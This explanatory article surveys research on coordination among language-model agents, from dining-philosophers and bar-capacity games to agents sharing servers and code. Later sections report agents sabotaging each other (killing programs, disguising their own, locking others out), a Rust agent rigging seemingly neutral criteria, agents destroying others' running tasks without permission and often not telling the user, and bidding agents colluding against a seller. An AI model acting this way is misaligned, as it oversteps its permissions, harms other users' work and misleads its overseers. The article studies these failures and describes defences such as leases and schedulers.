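*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem, with five copies of one model as the philosophers. In each step, every philosopher learns who holds the two forks beside it, then grabs the left or right fork, releases what it holds, or waits. A philosopher with both forks at the end of a step eats and puts them down. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. A game lasts up to 30 steps, and each model played 20 or 30 games. The instructions explain deadlock and ask the philosophers to avoid it, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly.

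In one version of the game, all five philosophers choose at the same moment. In the other, they take turns, and each sees what the previous ones did. The table shows the average number of meals the whole group ate per game.

| Player | Deadlock, all at once | Meals, all at once | Deadlock, taking turns | Meals, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 13.4 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 13.7 | 60% | 2.3 |
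| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 13.1 | 25% | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 8.1 | 0% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 4.4 | 0% | 1.7 |
| Random actions | 13.3% | 9.1 | 0% | 1.4 |

When all five agents chose at once, every model deadlocked more often than a program that acted at random. Copies of a model that reason alike tend to reach for the same side at the same time, which random players rarely do. If all five take the left fork in the first step, none can pick up a second, which is the deadlock Dijkstra described.

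The samples are too small to distinguish GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from that of random play. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 11 to 47 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 5 to 30 per cent for random play. Random play produced a third fewer meals than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 deadlocked more than twice as often as GPT-5.2 but ate about as much, so their groups either deadlocked late in the game or recovered.

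They could get moving again because "deadlock" has a looser meaning here than in the work of Coffman and colleagues. Hasan and BusiReddyGari record a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no philosopher has two, but it need not be permanent because the philosophers can release their forks. They also record one when time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals. The second rule accounts for Claude Opus 4.5's 60 per cent when taking turns. Its philosophers chose to wait about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini's, and the games ran out of time.

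Gemini's deadlock rate was zero when its five philosophers took turns, even though they ate a total of only 1.7 meals a game, so in most games at least one ate nothing. The paper does not explain why Claude's slow games count as deadlocks and Gemini's do not. The results for taking turns are therefore weak evidence of which model coordinates better.

### Does the protocol decide, or the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often, under different conditions. All five philosophers still acted simultaneously.

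| Change | Deadlock | Meals per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4.4 |
| Instructions that leave out the goal | 100% | 0 |
| A record of the last three steps | 85% | 4.4 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 4.2 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 16.7 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 16.0 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 17.6 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 8.3 |
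| A rule for which fork to grab first | 0% | 22.0 |

One round of messages probably fails because all five agents announce the same plan at once, read that the others have the same plan, and change it in the same way. Over three rounds they have time to settle on different roles, and they then did what they had announced 76 per cent of the time. The extra rounds need four to five times as many calls to the model.

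Under the rule for grabbing forks, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, which makes a circular wait impossible. This rule produced the most meals and the least fair distribution of any test. Two of the five philosophers always reach first for the same fork as a lower-numbered neighbour, who wins every tie. If that neighbour reaches for the fork again straight after eating, the other never eats. The rule therefore ended the deadlock but probably starved two philosophers. All 20 games had the same number of meals and the same fairness score, which suggests that the model followed the rule exactly.

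Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether the agents coordinate. Their tests show that the protocol matters, but not that capability is unimportant. A suitable protocol was enough to make Gemini, the weakest model, succeed, but they did not try the protocol changes on the other models, which had less room to improve. Under identical conditions, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of games and Gemini in 90 per cent, a gap too large to be chance.

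Following a rule for grabbing forks is weak evidence of ability, since a few lines of ordinary code can do it without error. The three rounds of messages are better evidence, because the philosophers had to work out their roles themselves. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the deadlock rates may no longer hold, but their cause still applies to any group of identical agents that must act at once.

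In the dining philosophers game, Gemini's agents deadlocked in 10 per cent of games with ten philosophers, far less often than with five. Deadlock requires all ten to hold exactly one fork at the same moment. In the other well-known game, a larger group of similar agents is no safer.

### The capacity game

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur posed a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Everybody would like to go, but only if the bar isn't too crowded, and everybody has to decide at the same time. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) gives 60 per cent full as a typical limit. The bar can stand for a set of charging points, a wireless channel or a server. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if all expect an empty bar, all go.

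The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang later simplified the El Farol bar problem to the minority game, in which an odd number of agents choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. According to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), agents that all predict in the same way either fall into repeating cycles or leave capacity unused.

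A simple way to share the bar is for each agent to toss a weighted coin. If there are C places and N agents, each goes with probability C/N, so that on average exactly C agents turn up. Overload is then a matter of chance, and its probability is easy to calculate:

- **Three agents, one place.** Each goes with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody goes is (2/3)³ = 8/27. The chance that exactly one goes is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27, or 25.9 per cent, is the chance of overload.
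- **Four agents, two places.** Each goes with probability 1/2, so there are 16 equally likely outcomes. Three agents go in four of them and all four go in one, so the chance of overload is 5/16, or 31.25 per cent.

Tossing coins is what agents can do without any coordination, and the result is far from the best possible. If the four agents took turns in fixed pairs, they would fill both places every time and never overload them.

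Agents do worse than the coin if they reason alike. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the formula for how much demand varies when each agent goes with probability *p* and the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same:

variance of demand = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Suppose 100 agents share 60 places and each goes half the time, so average demand is 50. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation of demand is 5 and they overload the resource in fewer than 2 per cent of rounds. If the correlation between any two agents' choices, ρ, is only 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 12 and they overload it in roughly a fifth of rounds. Doubling both the agents and the places would cut the independent agents' overloads to about 0.2 per cent of rounds, because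 their random choices average out, but it would hardly reduce the correlated agents' overloads.

Language-model agents could easily become correlated in this way, because they may run on the same model or on models with similar training, and they see the same history. If the bar was empty twice in a row, they may all conclude that it will be empty again.

### Larger models overloaded the bar more often

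Mori and Johnson tested commercial models in groups of three or four that shared one or two places at a bar for 30 to 100 rounds. Each agent received the number of agents and places and the attendance in recent rounds, usually the last five to ten. It scored +1 for going when there was room or staying away when the bar was overloaded, and −1 otherwise. The researchers also gave most agents a personality in the instructions, such as cautious or optimistic.

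With four agents and two places, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the bar in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8 per cent, compared with 31.25 per cent if each agent decided by tossing a coin. Mori and Johnson take this as a sign that better reasoning makes agents more alike and the group less safe. But they warn that their 43 runs varied several things at once, including the agents' personalities and how they added randomness, so the difference may not come from the models' size. They give no confidence intervals for the difference.

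The coin is also an unfair standard for agents told to maximise their own score. If the other three agents each go half the time, an agent that goes wins half the time, and one that stays away wins only one time in eight, so each agent gains by going more than half the time. This advantage disappears only when everybody goes about 65 per cent of the time, and four independent agents who do that overload two places in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as these independent, selfish players, and the larger ones overloaded the bar about 16 percentage points more often than such players would. Mori and Johnson make a related calculation for three agents and one place, and find that the strategy that produces the most winners causes overload in half of all rounds.

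The experiments in that setting used only the larger models and gave all three agents in a group the same personality. The results depended strongly on the instructions.

| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

Correlation between the agents' choices probably contributed little to these overloads. Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity, which is 3 when three agents' choices are uncorrelated, was between 2.88 and 2.98 in all four groups. Three independent agents that each go 80 per cent of the time would overload a single place in 90 per cent of rounds. Correlation makes demand vary more around its average, but here the average was too high because the optimists went too often. A designer could lower the average by telling each agent how often to go.

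Access to the bar was also very unequal. When the researchers sorted all 154 agents by behaviour, nearly half went about 85 per cent of the time and mostly found the bar overloaded. A quarter went only 20 per cent of the time, and their longest wait for a place averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents never got a place in 100 rounds. A monitor that checked only for overload would miss this starvation.

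### Half as many places as agents

Neil Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, asked whether more elaborate agents are always worse. Seven agents competed for one to six places. They ran on old models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) small enough that they might fit on a cheap device. Each model predicted the next attendance figure from recent ones. A separate program then calculated the chance that there would be room by adding up the probabilities the model gave to figures within capacity. Depending on an adjustable setting, the agent followed that forecast or went against it.

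Johnson compared five versions. In the simplest, the agents toss coins. Others add a mix of different models, learning from results, and finally groups, which he calls tribes. When there were fewer than about half as many places as agents, the coin tossers caused the least overload. When there were clearly more places than that, the agents with mixed models and learning brought overload close to zero. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars to run identical, cheap software if it has two charging points, and to pay for varied models that learn if it has five.

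The comparison depends on the information each version has. Johnson sets the coin tossers' probability to C/N, the ratio of places to agents. The other versions receive neither number. The program that turns their forecasts into decisions does use C, but average demand in the version with groups stays at three or four agents even when there are more places. Seven agents with no information, each tossing a fair coin, would average about the same, 3.5. The table shows how often seven agents would overload the resource with each kind of coin.

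| Places | Coin weighted by places per agent | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

With seven agents, the coin that causes overload less often changes between three and four places. Neither coin involves any intelligence, yet this is the crossover Johnson found. His most elaborate agents overloaded a single place in 91.5 per cent of rounds, about as often as a fair coin would. The likeliest explanation for the crossover is that one version of the agents aims to fill every place, while the others go about half the time however many places there are. When there are plenty of places, going half the time avoids overload by leaving some empty, which would waste capacity at a charging station.

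When only two places were available, groups reduced overload by about 12 percentage points compared with the same agents without groups. The agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, so no more than about half of them moved together. But a separate layer of code with rules for loyalty and defection created the groups, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form them on their own.

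### Copies that cannot stay out of each other's way

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) measure the correlation directly in *Crowded at the Frontier*. They had 11 agents play the minority game for 100 rounds, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For the last 50 rounds, they measured how much the vote varied from round to round, on a scale where 1 is the variation expected from 11 fair coin flips.

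Eleven copies of the small model scored 1.00, the same as coin flips, and eleven copies of the large model scored 2.59. The average correlation between two copies of the large model was 0.16. With that correlation, Mori and Johnson's formula predicts a swing of 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times that of independent agents, almost exactly the measured value. Agents lost an average of 0.40 points a round in the large-model group and 0.26 in the small-model group. Agents choosing by coin flip would lose about 0.25, because the larger side always loses.

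The large model may still help its owner while it is rare. One copy among ten small models scored 0.11 points a round more than they did, a difference within the margin of error. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points a round less than the small models. Each setting had only one to three runs, all with the same two models and the same instructions.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, found the same weakness in a simpler task. They asked 16 models and a group of people to name something, such as a letter or a city, and rewarded them either for matching a partner or for differing. Each model's partner was a copy of itself. When trying to match, copies gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time, and people 31 per cent. When trying to differ, copies still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, and people 4 per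 cent. The models often reasoned correctly in writing that they should pick something obscure, but their copies then picked the same obscure thing.

Random choice would solve this, but models are poor at it. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that language-model agents struggle to carry out randomised strategies without outside help. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number every round. This lowered the correlation between the large copies in two of three settings, but the agents made little use of the numbers. Only 58 per cent of the large model's choices matched the obvious rule of picking side A when the number was below one half, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The copies gained no reliable advantage from the numbers.

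Other remedies worked better. Ballestero and colleagues found fewer accidental matches when they paired different models, gave the agents different personas, or had a model write a long list of answers and then pick one at random. Mori and Johnson suggest letting the model set only the probability of going and having ordinary code make the random choice.

Newer models may also have less trouble in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents that they were copies of the same model and had them play a single round without talking. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat this benchmark in nearly every kind of game. Several smaller open models did far worse than the benchmark in games that reward players for choosing differently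 from each other.

Two copies given the same instructions can do no better than choose at random in such a game, so something must have distinguished the copies in each successful pair. The paper calls the agents Players 1 and 2. If their instructions did too, each copy could have used its number to choose its side, much as Dijkstra's philosophers use numbered forks to decide which to pick up first. Because of the cost, the researchers did not run the two frontier models in groups of four to six. In two-option congestion games played in groups, most of the open models did worse than the benchmark, but DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 did better.

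Correlated behavior among agents is sometimes beneficial. Ross and So (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a financial market with language-model traders and found that more capable models behaved more alike. Adding more of these traders lowered the market's risk when their shared reasoning was accurate, but became a liability when they shared the same misinformation. In the capacity game, an accurate shared forecast does not help, because it stops being accurate once everyone acts on it.

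Showing agents more of each other's past choices can make coordination worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5 7B played the El Farol game for 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw only an anonymous summary of the previous round. The group's total score tended to fall as agents saw more of the others' past choices. The network's shape also mattered, and scores were lowest when it had two tight clusters joined by a narrow link. Similarly, in DPBench, a record of past steps did not help Gemini, but several rounds of discussion about what to do next did. Discussion helps because it lets agents divide the roles, instead of all reacting to the same history in the same way.

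### Bidding for shares of one resource

An agent in the capacity game takes a whole place or none. Bandwidth, computing time and electricity can be divided, and the Kelly mechanism, which the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed for communication networks in 1997, shares them in proportion to bids. If agent *i* bids xᵢ and the capacity is C, then

share of agent *i* = C × xᵢ / (sum of all bids)

and the agent pays its bid. On a link of 100 megabits per second, bids of 3, 1 and 1 buy 60, 20 and 20. The shares always add up to the capacity, so the agents cannot overload the link. Correlated behaviour also does less damage than at the bar. If every agent doubles its bid at the same moment, the shares stay the same and only the price rises.

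The mechanism is not strategyproof, because a large bidder knows that its own bid raises the price and so bids less. Suppose one unit of the resource is available, worth 2 to agent A and 1 to agent B. Giving it all to A would produce the highest total value, 2. At the Nash equilibrium A bids 0.44 and B bids 0.22, so A gets only two thirds and the total value is 1.67, or 83 per cent of the maximum. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis that the total at equilibrium is always at least 75 per cent of the maximum. The advantage of the mechanism is that each agent sends a single number, far less information than the VCG auctions proposed for drones require when agents can receive any share.

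In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro bid against each other under this rule. Agents told to maximise profit in the current round only settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise profit over many rounds, in this game and in a related one about production quantities, changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first moves. When the instructions did not mention rounds, play became unstable.

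In the test that Yao and colleagues emphasise, two agents bid for a unit worth 2 to each of them. At equilibrium both bid 0.5, get half the unit and make a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes 0.9. The agents lowered their bids together towards this level within ten rounds. The researchers describe this as a tendency to cooperate, but they had told the agents in the instructions that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advised them to bid low as a signal, match a partner who did the same and punish one who did not.

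Yao and colleagues also say that the agents reach the social optimum, but they count only the bidders' profits. The two agents divide the resource as before, and their combined profit rises by 0.8 because the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The operator of a busy server would call this collusion. When bids are low, the price also no longer shows how scarce the resource is, which is the information that makes the mechanism useful.

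It is unclear whether people would do the same. Bidding for a share resembles what economists call a Tullock contest, and *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published comparison of language models and humans in one. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) notes that only a few researchers have studied repeated bidding, though it cites a proof that bids settle at the equilibrium if every agent follows one particular bidding rule.

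With more than two agents, the low bids appeared only when each agent could see every other agent's bid. When the agents saw only the total of the bids, they behaved erratically, although the total is all an agent needs to work out its best bid. An operator could therefore hinder collusion by publishing only the total, but the resulting prices might be too erratic to show how scarce the resource is.

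## AI agents on shared servers and code

Agents on a real computer can overwrite one another's files or stop one another's programs, whereas agents in the games described so far could only take a fork, visit a bar or place a bid. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of the AI company's Claude models flooded a shared job queue, abandoned conflicting changes to shared code, and sabotaged one another over a running program they shared.

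### Flooding a job queue

In the queue experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The missing rule was exponential back-off with jitter. A program that doubles its wait after each failed request, up to about a minute, sends roughly 60 requests an hour, while one that retries 30 times a second sends 108,000.

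If a system gives each free slot to whichever request arrives next, an agent that sends requests less often loses slots to agents that don't, so it may have good reason not to slow down alone. A waiting list would solve this, because each job would keep its position and repeated requests would gain nothing. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

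### Overload in production

Similar overloads occur outside the laboratory. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided it needed to design for 30 times its scale at the time, mainly because of coding agents, as its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, wrote that April.

GitHub (2026) describes two failures in August 2026 in which demand exceeded capacity. On 17 August a new traffic peak overwhelmed the machines that distribute requests in one data centre. A bug in a client program's retry code then sharply increased traffic to an internal login service, which slowed recovery. The incident lasted more than seven and a half hours. On 26 August a burst of events saturated a database that GitHub's automated jobs depend on. GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker, a switch that cuts incoming work when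 a service shows signs of stress, so engineers had to limit traffic by hand. They set the first limits too high to protect the database fully. GitHub is now adding a circuit breaker and reviewing its retry rules. It does not say how much of the traffic on those two days came from agents.

Agents also compete for access to the models they run on. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report in *HiveMind* that on 15 April 2026 they started 11 coding agents that shared one account with a model provider. Three lost their connections and failed, each after using about 45,000 tokens, the units of text that models process. The researchers believe that all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

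Researchers built a central scheduler that all the agents' calls to a shared model pass through. It limits how many calls run at once, raises the limit gradually while replies are fast, and halves it when they slow down or fail, much as TCP adjusts its congestion window. It also ranks tasks by priority and retries failed calls. In simulations with 10 to 50 agents, 72 to 100 per cent of agents failed without the scheduler, compared with 0 to 18 per cent with it.

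The simulated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from, which exaggerates the scheduler's benefit. When the scheduler only limited the number of simultaneous calls, 82 per cent of agents still failed in one scenario. Retrying was its most important feature, so agents that backed off and retried on their own might achieve much of the gain without a central scheduler.

The server that runs a model can also become congested. It stores working data for each agent's conversation in the memory of its graphics processors. When this memory fills up, the server discards the data of agents waiting for a tool to finish, and has to recompute it when they resume. In *CONCUR*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that recomputation took 49 per cent of total time in one run, and that adding agents reduced throughput. Their controller limits the number of active agents, again with a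 rule borrowed from TCP. It raised throughput by up to 4.09 times with one model and 1.90 times with another.

### Merge conflicts among coding agents

Programmers who share a project usually edit their own copies and then submit a pull request, a proposal to merge their changes into the main version. If two people have changed the same lines, the software cannot combine the changes automatically, and somebody has to resolve the merge conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 79 per cent of which were open at the same time as another agent's. The researchers replayed 601 pairs of pull requests, with both in each pair from the same type of agent, and 20 per cent of the pairs conflicted. They chose the sample deliberately, so the rate across all projects may differ.

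In Anthropic's code experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the decline was steepest for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them.

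Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score based on the share of each file that other agents wrote, with more weight on files the agent mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another of equal length would score 0.18. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and relatively high code sharing. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

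All the games were bad, so a high merge rate shows that agents avoided conflicts, not that they built good software. Giving agents separate files works well when a project divides into independent parts, but less well when one agent's code depends on another's, because there may be no agent working on the connection between them.

Copies of one model can also clash by accident, as they did in the dining philosophers problem. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their separate lines of work.

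One remedy is for agents to announce what they are working on. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) reports that a shared log of claims cut the share of work that duplicated a teammate's task from 78 per cent to zero and more than tripled useful throughput. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claim whole files before editing them. Its main tests had no semantic conflicts, which occur when changes merge as text but do not work together. The reported rate of such conflicts was 5 to 10 per cent in an earlier system that let agents edit the same file at the same time.

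Warning agents about a conflict doesn't prevent it if the warning arrives after the edit. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares a program that warns agents about conflicts with a planner that never schedules conflicting tasks at the same time. Across nine scripted scenarios, the warnings reduced merge conflicts from 13 to 12, and the planner reduced them to zero. When 2 to 32 agents rewrote one file at the same time, the warnings had no effect.

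Central control of merging has its own risks. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue, which merges pull requests in order, caused some merges to undo earlier changes. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 projects.

### Why locks suit agents badly

A planner can keep tasks apart only if it knows beforehand what each will change, and agents often work that out as they go. The traditional alternative is a lock. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents claim tasks in a shared file that only one could edit at a time. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or edited the file without holding it. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would.

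Anthropic used a lock more successfully when agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it. An agent that found a task taken had to pick another instead of waiting.

Cursor replaced its lock with a rule that a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge, agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. The company eventually had planner agents divide the project among workers, each with its own copy of the code. It also tried having one agent check and merge everything, but that agent became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that after Cursor removed it, the system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes per hour. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors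 because requiring every change to be perfect had brought the system to a halt.

Databases handle simultaneous changes with transactions, groups of reads and writes that the system treats as a unit. Their usual standard of correctness is serializability, which means the result must match what the transactions would have produced if run one at a time in some order. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two careful agents violate it. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of a program on a cluster of servers. Agent B had to make a test copy of one of those services. A listed the services before B's copy existed, and B read the faulty version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version. If either had finished before the other started, the copy would have been correct.

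Databases have two main ways to prevent this. With two-phase locking, a transaction locks everything it reads or changes and keeps the locks until it finishes. With optimistic control, it takes no locks but has to start again if something it read has changed. These methods work well when a transaction takes milliseconds. Agents take minutes and often read far more than they need, so they either hold many locks for a long time or discard a lot of work.

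Locking also leads to deadlock. In the example, both agents first read widely, and each then needed to change something the other had locked for reading. Taking locks in a fixed order, as with Dijkstra's numbered forks, is hard for agents because they don't know at the start what they will need.

Lyu and colleagues propose notifying agents instead. Their system works as follows:

1. It ranks the agents before they start.
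2. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies the later one.
3. The notified agent judges whether the change matters and redoes only the steps it affects.
4. If two agents' changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes them and reapplies them in rank order.

This requires a way to undo each change. The system holds actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or a payment, until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

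The ranking prevents livelock. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, and one agent must set *x* to half of *y* while another must set *y* to half of *x*. If they act at once, both values become 4. If each agent then learns of the other's change and corrects its own, both values become 2, then 1, and so on without end. With a ranking, the first agent sets *x* to 4 and never has to react to the second. The second sets *y* to 2, half of the new *x*, and both are done.

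Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on the example above and on ten workloads, each run ten times:

| Method | Time in the example | Copy correct? | Average speed over ten workloads (one at a time = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Yes | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | about 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
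| Notification and repair | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

Across the ten workloads, uncoordinated agents got the right result in only 13 per cent of trials. Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic control used 1.83 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time. Notification used 1.15 times as many and failed in five of 100 trials, when an agent misjudged whether a change mattered. The researchers paired tasks so that they would conflict and ran only two agents per workload, so the results don't show how the method would perform with dozens. The method also requires every agent to use tools that declare what they read and change.

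### Three agents with incompatible orders

None of these methods helps if the agents' instructions are incompatible. In Anthropic's third experiment, three copies of one model shared a server, and each had to convert the same Python program to a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

All the models tested soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. They started by replacing each other's versions, then escalated to automatically stopping each other's programs, disguising their own, and shutting each other out of the server.

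Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted them by outcome:

- **Force.** One agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one agent gave up.
- **Truce.** All the agents agreed to stand down or settled the matter in another way.
- **Unsettled.** The conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In many truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. These figures cover only the final outcome. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce, so agents may have done damage even in episodes that ended in a truce.

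A lock would not have resolved this conflict, because it only stops agents from changing the program at the same moment. Suppose the target languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript, and the agents took turns. The program would end up in the language of whichever agent went last. All six possible orders meet the database standard of correctness, even though the final language could be any of the three. If the first agent kept the lock forever, the language would depend on who arrived first. Lyu and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from their guarantee, which assumes that the tasks are compatible in any order. They class anything else as a mistake in the instructions.

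Only the people who gave the orders, or someone with authority over them, can settle this priority conflict, because the agents don't know why each person wanted a particular language or whose decision counts. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare how fast the program ran in each language. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when Rust won, the others gave up their own assignments. The agents resolved the conflict peacefully, but they dropped two users' orders because of a contest those users had not agreed to, and speed may not have been what the users cared about.

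Whether anyone can rank conflicting orders depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. A manager can settle a dispute within one company, and shared rules can name someone to settle disputes between companies, but on the open internet there may be nobody who can decide.

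### Leases and permission to override

Agents need a safe default for conflicts that nobody has resolved yet. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a running task already holds something they need, such as graphics memory or a meeting room. The agents could technically stop that task but had no permission to do so. Ideally, an agent would first look for a way to do its own task without affecting the other. If it found none, it would report the conflict and let the user decide.

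Xie and colleagues tested agents running on 17 models in 268 cases, each built so that the agent's task conflicted with an existing one. The agents completed their own task at the expense of the existing one in 44.5 per cent of runs, with rates from 25 to 61 per cent depending on the model and the software it ran in. They explicitly recognised the conflict in 65 per cent of runs and deliberately interfered in more than two thirds of those. Instructing the agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the overall rate of takeovers only to 38 per cent. In about a third of the successful takeovers, the final message to the user mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Because every case contained a conflict, these figures don't measure how often takeovers happen in ordinary use.

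*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) protects healthy tasks with leases, which are claims on a resource that expire unless the holder renews them. Each lease also records who owns the task, whether the task is still running properly, whether others can share the resource, and whether overriding the claim needs explicit permission. A program between the agents and the computer checks each action against the leases. If an action would destroy a healthy task and the agent lacks permission for that specific override, the program refuses the action and suggests an alternative, such as waiting or using a different resource.

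The table shows the results for 60 conflicts, averaged over two models.

| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent destroyed the existing task | Runs in which it completed its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 98.3% |
| Instruction to protect existing tasks | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| Lock on each resource | 87.5% | 98.3% |
| Ban on destructive commands | 0% | 10.8% |
| Leases | 0% | 91.7% |

The lock made no difference because it controlled only the order in which agents acted, not whether they were allowed to remove another task. The ban protected every existing task but also blocked harmless work. The two models were very small and chose from a fixed list of actions, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would work with stronger agents.

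A healthy task that fails to renew its lease in time loses its protection. Agents with full administrator rights can also bypass the checks, and some agents in Anthropic's language experiment had those rights. Without them, a lease would have let the first agent to claim the program keep control of it, much as historic rights protect an airline's slots, until someone with authority transferred it.
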